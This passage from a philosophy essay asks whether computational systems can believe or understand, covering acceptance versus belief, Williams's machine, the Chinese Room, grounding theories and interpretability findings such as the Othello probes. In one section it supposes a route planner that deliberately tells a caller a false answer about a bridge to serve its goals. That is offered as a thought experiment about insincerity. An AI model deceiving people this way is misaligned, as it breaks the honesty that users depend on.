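1. To believe a proposition is to be disposed to feel that it is true.
2. Using a proposition as a premise, however widely, does not guarantee any such feeling.
3. A computational model specifies only how a system uses its representations.
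4. So a computational model describes acceptance at most, and leaves belief out.

The example of the juror supports the second premise less than it seems to. She relies on the defendant's innocence only in the jury room. Outside it, she would not lend him her keys, and she would not be surprised if the police found the stolen goods in his garage. A functionalist can say that these responses show what she believes, without mentioning how she feels.

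A better case would be someone who relies on a proposition everywhere but does not feel that it is true. Alston comes close with a philosopher who accepts that people have free will. She announces this as her position, defends it and draws consequences from it, but the opposing arguments impress her too much for her to feel sure. Alston thinks acceptance brings nearly all the dispositions that belief brings, such as answering "yes" when asked and being surprised to learn otherwise. The main exception is the tendency to feel that the proposition is true. But he adds that a firm believer shows the shared dispositions with less hesitation. So even here, the person who lacks the feeling also uses the proposition more hesitantly, and a detailed enough model could include that difference.

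Cohen's distinction between acceptance and belief also affects how to read formal theories of belief. He held that people who accept some premises are committed to accepting what they see follows from them, though they may not believe it. The belief sets in the AGM theory of belief revision contain everything their members imply, so they fit Cohen's notion of acceptance better than his notion of belief.

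Cohen's definitions imply that a computer that feels nothing believes nothing, however it uses the sentences it stores. Using them does not automatically count as accepting them either, because acceptance is a policy that one adopts voluntarily, and the planner's engineers chose its policy for it. Mosterín reports that Cohen tied acceptance to language, so that animals and infants can have beliefs but cannot accept anything. Unlike an infant, a computer that used language and chose its own premises but had no feelings would accept things without believing them.

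### Unconscious belief as a test

A theory that ties belief to feeling has to allow for the many beliefs that a person is not thinking about. Cohen's definition does, because it requires only a disposition to feel that something is true. The driver still believes while she is asleep that the bridge is closed, because she would feel it to be true if she woke up and thought about it.

Some beliefs seem to stay hidden even when a person thinks about them. Mosterín describes a man who grew up believing that the number 13 brings bad luck. He has looked at the evidence and rejected the idea, but he still avoids hotel rooms with that number, and Mosterín concludes that he still believes it. If the idea strikes him as false whenever he considers it, Cohen's definition implies that he doesn't believe it. Cohen could reply that something is blocking the feeling, since the definition covers only what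 *normally* happens. But then there must be some way to tell a blocked disposition from a missing one. The obvious evidence is that he avoids the rooms, which is part of the belief's functional role.

In *Knowledge and Belief*, Williamson describes a different case, in which Kerry read a history of China long ago and has forgotten doing so. In a quiz, answers about Chinese history pop into her head. She takes them for random guesses, but they are all correct, because traces of the book remain in her memory. One could say that she knows the answers without believing them, though Williamson thinks this reading has problems. Cohen's definition makes it easy to say that she doesn't believe them, because they don't feel true to her. A functionalist would find the case harder to judge, because her memory produces the right answers but she would not bet much on them.

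Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats feeling as one part of belief among several. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls a dispositional stereotype. It includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer; to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there; and to think in certain ways, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. On his account, to have the belief is to match this stereotype closely enough and in the respects that matter in the context.

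On this account, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even a feeling of assent is not sufficient, because a person may feel assent to a sentence she doesn't really understand. A failure to act doesn't always count against a belief either. Joe may not mention his beer to a thirsty visitor because he is stingy, but he still believes he has it and would act on that belief if the visitor left.

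In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people whose dispositions conflict, such as Ben, who has read that a bridge is closed but still drives towards it. Schwitzgebel would neither affirm nor deny that Ben believes the bridge is closed. He thinks we should describe in more detail what Ben is disposed to do, think and feel, and that this description would leave out no fact about his belief. By contrast, Cohen's definition counts Ben as believing the bridge is closed if he would feel this to be true when he thought about it.

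Schwitzgebel's account handles these cases better, because it does not have to treat the man who avoids room 13 as simply an unbeliever. Its answers are less definite, which he sees as an advantage. On this account, a machine with no experiences would lack a whole category of dispositions. That counts against saying that the machine believes anything, but not decisively, because it might still match the rest of the stereotype well enough for the purpose at hand.

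### The functionalist's reply about feeling

Alston says that to "feel" a proposition to be true is to find oneself struck by how things are, without working it out or deciding. This need not involve a sensation or an emotion. A model can include much of what Alston describes. For example, the planner's memory could immediately return "closed" with a high confidence score whenever the question of the bridge comes up. The planner could not change the score by choosing to, and its other parts would treat the question as settled unless new evidence arrived. The answer would then be immediate and involuntary, unlike an ordinary premise for a drill.

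A critic may answer that nothing in this description makes the planner *experience* the bridge as closed. It is hard to settle whether belief requires such an experience by looking at ordinary examples, because in people the experience and its effects usually occur together. Some defenders of the feeling condition therefore imagine a madman who has the experience without the effects. He feels completely convinced that the bridge is closed, but his conviction never leads him to avoid it, to draw any conclusion or to say that it is closed. If he still believes it, then belief is something other than its usual effects.

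David Lewis answered a similar case about pain by arguing that a state can count as pain in a madman, even if it doesn't play the role of pain in him, because it plays that role in most human beings. Functionalists can say the same about conviction. This reply works for an abnormal member of a normal species but not for a creature that is the only one of its kind. But many people's intuitions about such a creature are weak. If the conviction affects nothing the creature thinks or does, it is unclear why we should call it a belief about the bridge instead of a strange feeling.

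So the feeling condition is strongest if belief must be conscious, or at least able to become conscious. A description of how the planner uses its sentences would then leave something out. But a machine might still have the missing part, since it might be conscious for reasons the description does not mention.

### Why nobody can believe at will

Descartes thought that assent is an act of the will. If he was right, a planner might lack something that people have, because rules determine what enters its premise store. But Bernard Williams argues in *Deciding to believe* (1973), an essay in *Problems of the Self*, that people cannot believe things at will either.

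Williams thinks that believing at will is impossible. Blushing at will is different, because most people's inability to do it is just a fact about how they are built, and someone might exist who could. His reason is that beliefs "aim at truth", by which he means partly that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Suppose the driver could make herself believe at will that the bridge is open. She could then do so whether or not it was open, and she would know that she could. But if she knew that she had produced the state without regard to the truth, she could not go on treating it as her view of the bridge.

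*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a philosophy course handout, sets out this argument and several objections. One objection is that people might be able to choose a belief only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The argument may not apply to someone with this limited power, because she could not believe things regardless of the evidence. Another objection is to the assumption that a person with the power could catch herself using it. People know that they can forget things, although nobody can know that she has forgotten a particular fact while she still forgets it. A defender can reply that forgetting is not an action, and that people ordinarily know what they can do because they know what they are doing.

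Williams's second argument begins from perception. A person normally comes to believe that a bridge is closed *because* it is closed and her eyes are working. A state she could switch on at will would have no regular connection with her surroundings, so it would not be a belief about them.

Neither argument rules out indirect methods. If a rich eccentric offered the driver a thousand pounds to believe that the bridge was open, she could not do so just by deciding to. But if she was in charge of the bridge, she could open it, look at it and so come to believe that it was open. She could also visit a hypnotist. Williams considers a man whose son has apparently drowned and who wants to believe that the boy is alive. If he really wants his son to be alive, hypnosis cannot give him that. If he only wants relief from his misery, the plan is coherent but deeply irrational. Williams suspects that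 the man would have to get rid of every other belief that pointed to the truth, and might lose touch with reality altogether.

These arguments show that people do not ordinarily choose their beliefs, so a computational model loses little by leaving out a decision to believe.

### Williams's machine

Williams did think that belief involves the will in another way, and he described a machine to explain how. The machine collects information from its surroundings and forms some of its internal states on the basis of others, by a process at least something like inference. It prints messages that are true or false, and a device distinguishes its assertions from its hypotheses. The planner, with its camera and two stores, is nearly such a machine.

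Williams denied that the machine has beliefs. He said that it has only "B-states", and gave this reason:

1. A belief is an internal state that a person's assertions may represent or misrepresent.
2. For misrepresentation to be insincere, the person must be able to decide to say something other than what she believes.
3. The machine's messages come straight from its internal states. If it prints something else, it has broken down, and it has not lied.
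4. So its states are not beliefs in the full sense.

He was willing to say that the machine *knows* things, such as when an aircraft leaves. People usually ask who knows something because they want a reliable source, and the machine can be one. He concluded that a machine can be much less sophisticated and have knowledge than it would need to be to have beliefs. This reverses the common view that knowledge is belief with something added.

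The argument has trouble with believers who cannot lie. Suppose the driver takes a drug that makes her blurt out whatever she thinks. For the next hour she has no more control over her statements than the machine has over its printouts, but she does not seem to stop believing that the bridge is closed. Williams could say that she still has the ability to lie and that the drug only blocks it. He could not say this about a toddler who has never learned to deceive anyone. He might treat the toddler as he treats animals, whose beliefs he calls "somewhat impoverished". When a rabbit runs from a fox mask, nobody can say whether it took the mask for a fox or just for a predator. But that uncertainty is about the rabbit's concepts and has nothing to do with whether rabbits can lie, so the ability to be insincere may not be what separates full belief from the impoverished kind.

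A functionalist can accept Williams's condition and try to meet it. Suppose the planner also serves a security firm and has the goal of keeping thieves away from the firm's vans. It holds "the bridge is closed" in its premise store and sends the vans upstream. When an unknown caller asks about the bridge, it predicts that a truthful answer would reveal the new route, compares the likely results of several answers and says that the bridge is open. The planner is still working properly, and both its routes and its false answer depend on the stored sentence.

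The system would hardly be deciding what to say if the engineers had only written a rule to tell strangers the opposite of whatever was in the store. The false answer has to come from the planner's goals and its estimate of what the caller will think. How much of this a system needs before it can lie is debatable, but the requirement concerns how its parts work together. Williams allowed that there might be some machine to which we could properly ascribe beliefs. His argument excludes machines that cannot choose what to say. Whether present chatbots can be insincere has to be tested by experiment.

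### Beliefs and opinions

Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1971 that people have two layers of attitudes. The lower layer consists of degrees of confidence, which rise and fall with the evidence and guide behaviour as they do in other animals. The upper layer consists of sentences a person has assented to. De Sousa compared assent to a bet in which only the truth is at stake. Daniel Dennett took up the idea in 1978 and called what a person acquires by assenting an "opinion". In Dennett's view, animals have beliefs but cannot have opinions, because opinions need language.

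*Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* makes a related distinction between beliefs revealed by choices, such as which bets a person takes, and assent to sentences. The two can conflict, as when a man who avoids room 13 holds the opinion that the number is harmless but still believes it is dangerous.

The distinction lets functionalists agree with the critics that assent is sometimes a separate act. They can say that this act produces opinions, and that most beliefs do not depend on it. They can also describe the act in functional terms. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, for example, explains acceptance as a mechanism that controls how far a belief affects reasoning and action. The juror still believes that the defendant is guilty, but the mechanism keeps this belief from influencing her vote.

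A thermostat may have something like beliefs, but it has no opinions. A program that only printed sentences might have what looked like opinions without the underlying beliefs, so that no expectation or choice depended on what it printed. Finding a system's opinions therefore does not show that it has the beliefs that usually go with them.

### A rule that stops Carroll's regress

The remaining objection concerns how a thinker infers one belief from another. Lewis Carroll's tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers but still does not draw the conclusion.

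A computer program can stop this regress at the start. For example, a planner might have stored "the bridge is closed" and "if the bridge is closed, the number 9 will be late". If the engineers add *modus ponens* to the store as one more sentence, the planner has three sentences and does nothing with them. If they instead write it as an instruction to add *Y* whenever the store contains *X* and "if *X* then *Y*", the planner adds "the number 9 will be late" and needs no further premise. It carries out the instruction without first evaluating whether to follow it, whereas the tortoise questions each new premise.

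This also bothers critics, because a program carries out a bad instruction as readily as a good one. Suppose an engineer mistakenly writes that whenever the store contains *Y* and "if *X* then *Y*", the program should add *X*. Now a late bus leads the planner to conclude that the bridge is closed, although the bus may just have had a flat tyre. We would blame the engineer. The critics say that the planner was not reasoning at all, and that the step was the engineer's under the correct rule as well as the faulty one.

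### Boghossian's taking condition

Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that someone who reasons must take her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition. In one of his examples, a depressed man thinks of how much suffering there is in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The first thought reliably causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first.

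Combined with Carroll's puzzle, the condition gives critics a dilemma for computational models:

1. A conclusion is a thinker's own only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason.
2. Suppose a model represents this by adding the sentence "these premises support that conclusion". The sentence is another premise, like the ones Achilles kept adding, and the model still has to get from the premises to the conclusion.
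3. Suppose the model uses a built-in rule instead. The rule then produces the conclusion whether or not the system takes anything to support it.
4. So representations and rules cannot make a conclusion the thinker's own.

The second step applies to people as much as to machines. If the driver's taking is just another belief, she too needs a way to get from it to her conclusion. Boghossian recognised this difficulty and suggested that we may have to treat following a rule as a basic capacity that nothing else explains. He also doubted that following a rule could consist in a disposition to behave in line with it. He took his reason from Saul Kripke, who argued that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions do not determine which rule they are trying to follow. These are serious problems, but a critic who leaves this capacity unexplained is not in a good position to say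 which physical systems lack it.

Functionalists can question the third step by comparing the planner with the depressed man. If he found out that he had not been having fun, he would have no reason to change his mind about the world's suffering, and his gloomy thought would probably remain. The planner, however, records that its conclusion about the bus depends on the closure, and withdraws the conclusion if the bridge turns out to be open. A more elaborate planner could also track how often its own steps had led to false predictions, and stop using the engineer's faulty instruction after a few late buses on days when the bridge was open. Such a system would draw its conclusions partly because of how well its premises had supported them.

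Even if the engineers built in the checking as well, as the critic can say, a built-in step is not obviously less one's own, since nobody chose the basic ways of thinking she began with. Williams considered a related worry, that if beliefs cause one another, it must be a miracle that the causes keep in step with good reasons. He replied that this counts one fact as two, because rational creatures just are creatures whose beliefs often cause others in ways that fit the rational connections between them. He did not say this about his machine, but the reply shows that a person's conclusion can be caused by her other beliefs and still be her own.

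### Belief as an answer to a question

Richard Moran argues that the thinker's own act plays a part in how people know what they believe. If someone asks the driver whether she believes that the bridge is closed, she considers the evidence about the bridge rather than studying her own behaviour or searching her memory for a sentence. She answers a question about herself by answering a question about the world, and in doing so she makes up her mind. Moran calls this relation between the two questions "transparency". Because it does not always hold, he sees it as something a rational person has to live up to.

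It fails for a woman in therapy who learns from her analyst that she believes her brother betrayed her. Her behaviour may convince her that she has the belief, but when she asks herself whether he did betray her, she sees no reason to think so. She can *attribute* the belief to herself but cannot *avow* it, or speak for it as her own view. Moran holds that more or better evidence about herself would not change this. He makes a similar point about someone who tosses a coin to settle a question, then tosses it again to make sure. The second toss adds nothing, because the coin had only the authority the person gave it.

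When someone asks the planner whether it believes that the bridge is closed, it checks its premise store. On Moran's view, this resembles the woman consulting her analyst's notes. Engineers could instead make the planner recheck the camera and the latest reports to answer, and update the store to match. Alex Byrne has argued that people learn what they believe by following a simple rule, roughly "if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*", and a planner could follow that rule too. Moran would object that a procedure for producing correct reports about oneself is not the same as taking a stand on the question. The functionalist will ask what taking a stand involves beyond settling the question by the evidence and then relying on the answer.

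Pamela Hieronymi replies that a believer is answerable for what she believes. If the driver believes that the bridge is closed, she has settled for herself the question of whether it is closed. Other people can therefore ask her for reasons that bear on that question, and if she finds she has none, she ought to reconsider. This also explains more simply why people can't believe at will. A thousand pounds may be an excellent reason to *want* to believe that the bridge is open, but it can't settle whether the bridge is open because it has no bearing on that question.

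Hieronymi calls it "manipulative control" when people produce a belief in themselves by hypnosis or by opening the bridge, because they then act on their own minds as they might act on any other object. As *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* reports, her point is that people control their beliefs by thinking about what is true, and that this differs from performing an action. She does not think the problem is that these methods take several steps, since cooking dinner does too and is fully voluntary.

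Kieran Setiya doubts that this is any kind of activity. In his view, a person who believes something for a reason has certain beliefs, including one about what the evidence shows, and some of these explain why she holds the others. He thinks her inference involves no further act. Hilary Kornblith objects instead to the common philosophical claim that people are passive when beliefs simply come to them and active when they reflect. He argues that reflection depends on processes that the person did not choose and mostly does not notice, such as those that bring some pieces of evidence to mind and not others. If those processes make ordinary belief passive, they make reflective belief passive too.

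Moran and Hieronymi can grant much of this. They do not claim that believing is an extra event inside the head, and answerability does not require one. But if Setiya and Kornblith are right, a critic cannot use Moran and Hieronymi's work to show that people perform an inner act that a computational model must omit. The critic can still claim that believers are answerable to reasons and to other people, which concerns how a system responds to challenges and what standing it has among the people who make them.

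### Which machines the conditions exclude

Feeling is the only one of these conditions that might exclude every machine. It would if belief requires conscious experience and no machine can be conscious, but the arguments that belief requires consciousness do not show that machines lack it. Williams's condition excludes the planner in its original form, but not a machine that can decide to mislead someone. Authorship could exclude all computers if built-in rules can never produce a thinker's own conclusions, but then it is hard to see how a brain could produce them either. If authorship instead requires a system to track what supports its conclusions and revise them when challenged, it excludes only machines that cannot do this.

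## Whether processing symbols can amount to understanding

Feeling, choice and authorship concern what a thinker does with a proposition she already understands. In 1980 John Searle denied that thermostats have beliefs and argued that no program, however good, gives a computer such understanding. On his view, a route planner that stores "the bridge is closed" understands nothing about bridges, so it has no proposition to assent to.

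### Understanding without assent, and assent without understanding

The driver can understand a report that the bridge is closed and reject it because she has just driven over the bridge. This is possible even under the Spinozan model, in which she briefly believes the report before rejecting it.

It is hard to say whether someone can assent to a claim she does not understand. Suppose a clerk at a bridge authority has a spreadsheet containing the formula σ = *My*/*I*, which gives the stress in a bending beam. He doesn't know what the letters stand for, but an engineer he trusts has told him that the formula is right. He will say it is true and would be surprised to hear otherwise. But he seems to believe only that the formula expresses some truth or other. He does not believe that a bending beam is under most stress at its top and bottom edges, although that follows from the formula.

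Newman made the same distinction. In his example, a child asks what lucerne is and hears that it is *Medicago sativa*. If the child repeats this, Newman says, he is speaking like a parrot and assents to nothing about lucerne. He can still assent to the claim that the sentence is true, because he trusts the person who told him. If he hears instead that lucerne is food for cattle, and sees cows grazing, he can assent to that claim directly, although he has never knowingly seen the plant.

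A little understanding may be enough for belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the case of Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She could not tell him from any other mathematician, but when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she seems to say something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. She has a belief about Peano because other people's use of the name connects her to him. The clerk, too, understands what it is for a formula to be true. If Searle is right, a computer does not understand even that much, so it could not take a formula on trust.

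### The Chinese Room

Searle's main examples were programs that answered questions about stories. A story might describe a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story does not say. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story.

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and a rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. Although he doesn't know it, the people outside call some of the sheets "stories", others "questions" and the ones he returns "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program,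 yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

The thought experiment supports a more general argument, which Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, later restated in a few lines:

1. Programs are purely formal. They pick out symbols by their form and not by what they mean.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
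3. Form is not the same as content, and does not suffice for it.
4. So running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

Searle calls the third step a simple logical truth. A string of shapes doesn't determine what it is about, but logic alone doesn't show that a physical system built to process such strings could not have thoughts about anything. The step therefore needs the thought experiment to support it.

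Searle believed that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He also accepted that a computer could simulate a brain. But a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he argued that simulating a brain likewise isn't enough to produce understanding.

According to the omission argument, a computational model contains representations, but nothing in the model takes them as true. Searle argues that the model's symbols don't represent anything on their own. If he is right, the planner's string "bridge closed" is about the bridge only because engineers and drivers treat it that way.

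### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many of Searle's critics answered that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the sheets of paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not, just as the driver understands English although none of her brain cells does. If this "systems reply" is right, the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that form is insufficient for content.

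Searle answered by having the man memorise the rule book, apply it in his head and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not understand Chinese. But something inside him might. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese whether the bridge is closed. He works through the rules and produces characters that mean "yes", then drives to the bridge. His answers in Chinese have no connection with what he himself believes, as one might expect if his head contained two separate minds. Searle found this idea absurd, saying that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese-speaking part knows only the order in which symbols follow one another.

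The man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but this does not show that the whole system understands nothing. The systems reply, however, gives no reason to think that the system does understand, apart from its convincing answers, and whether such answers show understanding is the question at issue.

The man's pointless drive suggests that his Chinese symbols need some connection with bridges. According to the "robot reply", a computer controlling a robot with a camera and limbs could understand its symbols because they would be connected to things. Searle noticed that this reply concedes that form does not suffice for content. He also imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he still only matches shapes.

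This is a good answer to anyone who thought the man would learn Chinese in there. But it again infers that the whole system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't, and that inference is what is at issue in the systems reply. Someone can accept Searle's conclusion about programs alone and still think a robot running the right program would understand.

### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in 1990 with a parody aimed directly at the premise that form does not suffice for content. They imagined someone who rejects James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

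1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not the same as luminance, and do not suffice for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism do not suffice for light.

To support the third step, this critic uses the Churchlands' example of a man waving a magnet in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory he should produce light, but the room stays dark. He does produce electromagnetic waves, but he would have to wave the magnet hundreds of trillions of times a second for anyone to see them. The Churchlands suggested that perhaps a man who shuffles symbols by hand is likewise working on far too small a scale for us to recognise that he is producing any understanding.

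Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical powers, which explain how they produce the effects of light, while formal symbols have none. That is true of symbols in the abstract, but a running machine is physical, and the state that stores "bridge closed" in the planner diverts traffic. The Churchlands showed that Searle needs more support for his premise than the impression the room makes on us, though they did not show that processing symbols produces understanding.

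The Churchlands expected little from traditional programs and more from networks like those in the brain. Searle therefore replaced the room with a gym full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in a network, and observed that none of them understands Chinese. The gym is closer than the room to a language model, but it makes a weaker case because nobody in it carries out the whole program, as the person in the room does, and nobody expects a single brain cell to understand anything.

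### Whether a computer needs an observer

Searle's Chinese Room was supposed to show that physical symbols do not have their meanings built in. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that they are not even symbols until someone treats them as symbols, and wrote that he should have seen this ten years earlier. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons, but one writer had suggested that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking. Searle thought that almost anything could count as a computer on the standard definition. By that definition, he said, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program.

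He admitted that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper claim was that computation always depends on an observer. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs unless someone used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, he thought, we could find patterns in the brain that match a program, but we could not discover that the brain was computing. If he was right, a computational model of the driver does not describe anything intrinsic to her brain.

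David Chalmers and others have replied that a system runs a program only if its states match the program's pattern, cause one another in the right way, and would have led to different results given different inputs. If the camera had shown an open road, the planner would have kept sending cars over the bridge. Someone could match the wall's molecules to one run of WordStar afterwards, but no tap on the wall would do what pressing a key does. An engineer can choose which voltage to call "1", just as she can choose between feet and metres, but her choice doesn't change which states lead to which.

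Searle could insist that such a pattern of causes is still not *computation* until someone interprets it. The word matters little to functionalists, who need only claim that the driver's inner states really are organised as the model describes. But the reply does not show that those states have content, because the planner's states could cause one another in this pattern without being about anything.

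### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A road map has derived intentionality, because it is about roads only through the people who make and read maps. Their thoughts seem to have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else's interpretation. If nothing had original intentionality, nobody could give maps their meaning. John Haugeland, who used this distinction to discuss computers, thought that computers cannot care about anything.

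A theory of original intentionality cannot rely on a reader inside the head who interprets the symbols, because the theory would then have to explain the reader's thoughts. Searle argues that computational theories do rely on such a reader. David Marr, for example, proposed that vision turns the image on the retina into a description of the scene, and Searle asks who reads that description.

Dennett answered by replacing the clever reader with a series of stupider ones. A machine can multiply six by eight by adding sixes, add by manipulating binary digits, and manipulate those digits with switches that understand nothing. Searle replies that someone still has to treat the switches as noughts and ones. Dennett's account explains how a mindless mechanism can complete a clever task, but not what would make any of the mechanism's states about bridges. Philosophers have tried to explain this without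 an inner reader through two main theories.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

According to conceptual role semantics, a word or an inner state gets its meaning from the part it plays in a thinker's reasoning. For example, someone means *and* by a word if she is disposed to infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* and *B* taken separately, and to infer each of them from "*A* and *B*". In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models. These models learn a great deal about how words are related, so on this theory they could learn what at least some words mean.

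Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many things without meaning have the same structure. Suppose a lamp at the bridge lights only if both of the bridge's gates are shut. Its circuit follows the pattern for "and", but it does not express the concept. In their view, the rules give "and" its meaning only if *A* and *B* already stand for propositions, so the theory cannot explain how a system comes to have propositions.

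Defenders can say that a lamp's circuit has almost no role, whereas the concept of a bridge is connected to thousands of others. But it is not obvious that more connections of the same kind would help. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, since each entry would lead only to more Chinese words. Some versions of the theory avoid this difficulty by counting causes and effects in the world as part of a concept's role, so that the sight of a barrier helps determine what "closed" means. Their defenders must then explain which of a state's many causes the state is about.

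### Causal links and a history of learning

The other main theory answers that question in terms of a state's history. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), an inner state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution or learning must have selected it because it carries that information. Such a state can be in error, as the frog's fly detector can, and no inner reader has to interpret it.

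A language model has had no contact with bridges, but the people who wrote its training text have. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how people learn about enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has been near it, yet what people say and think about it is still about uranium. To show how selection could work, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training on these preferences would strengthen the inner states that help produce true answers. For example, the answer "the bridge is closed" would earn a reward only if the bridge was closed. The function of these states would still be to help produce true answers, even if they sometimes led the model to a false one.

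Some argue, tentatively, that predicting text could be enough for understanding in some areas. Descriptions of situations far outnumber the situations themselves, so a network may predict text better by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions.

On this account, the robot reply is wrong about where meaning comes from. A language model does not gain new contents just by controlling a robot's motors. Adding a camera is not enough either, since the network might learn only about patterns in the images. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that recent robot systems are more interesting because developers train them on images, language and movements together, which favours states that help the systems act successfully.

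The standard objection to theories that use a thought's history to explain what it is about comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of him. The copy talks about bridges just as Davidson did, but no learning or selection has shaped its inner states, so on these theories its thoughts are not yet about anything. Some defenders of the theories accept this result. Other philosophers would define a state's function by what it now does for the system, and could allow that the copy has thoughts.

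A more practical worry is that actual judges reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake about the bridge, training will favour states that lead the model to repeat it, so the function of those states may be to track what judges believe. One reply is that judges usually want the truth and often find it. That seems fair for questions they can easily check, but less convincing for difficult ones.

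Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the link between a representation and what it refers to is what matters, but maintains that they have not solved the problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of such links if they are not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that having content is enough for understanding. But if they are right about content, Searle can no longer argue that a computer's states are about nothing except what people read into them, and he would need another reason to deny that it understands.

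### The Othello experiments

Both theories of content require inner states that do something, so researchers have tried to find such states in trained networks. An early example used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any line of enemy discs they trap. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict moves from lists of earlier moves alone, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

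The network learned to choose legal moves almost every time. To check whether it had just memorised games, the researchers trained another version on data that left out every game beginning with one particular opening move. That version still played legally in games that began with that move.

They then used probes, simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, to work out which discs were on which squares. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and a network might not use it. To test whether this network did, the researchers changed its activity to match a board on which one disc had a different colour, and the moves it predicted changed to fit the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's record of the board was simpler than it had first seemed. It marked discs as "mine" or "yours"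 instead of black or white.

In 2024 a group that included Adam Karvonen examined how the network computed the state of the board. They found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than one general procedure for turning over trapped discs. One rule, for example, covered what happens when a player moves to a particular square and the adjacent squares are already occupied.

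The original experiments are still good evidence that a network trained on sequences can learn more than which item tends to follow which. The later work makes its grasp of the game look less like a person's. Someone who understands how to trap discs applies the same principle all over the board, whereas the network seems to have learned the consequences case by case. Othello also has fixed rules and only 64 squares. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that ordinary text is much messier, and they expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited areas.

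### Signs of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco's most famous landmark".
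- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a rule that explains them.

Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released by the AI company Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's researchers found a "feature", or pattern of internal activity, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

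This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature works like a concept. They also find evidence that language models use shallow word statistics and memorised passages alongside such features. They therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanism carries out a given task than whether language models in general understand. That seems right, because a chatbot could plan a route using a rich representation of a bridge, then answer the next question by completing a familiar phrase.

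These findings do not refute Searle. The researchers have described the network's causal structure in more detail, but he denies that any such structure amounts to understanding if all it does is implement a program. The findings matter more to people who think a state's content depends on its role or history, because the researchers have identified particular states that might have the right role or history.

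### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view is much closer to Searle's. They think that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions and that language models have none, so they conclude that a chatbot's words mean nothing. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat. Even if they take her to be talking about the sports bat, what she said seems false, because she meant the animal.

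The intentions they require need not be conscious. Sita has the right intention if her thought about the animal explains why she says the sentence, and if she has some implicit grasp of what the words mean. They give several reasons for denying even this much to a language model:

- The software that prepares text for the model splits it into frequent strings of characters, which are often not units of meaning.
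- The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever meaning it has.
- Similar networks process proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the numbers identifies them as language.
- The system picks words partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sita chooses between different ways of expressing one thought.

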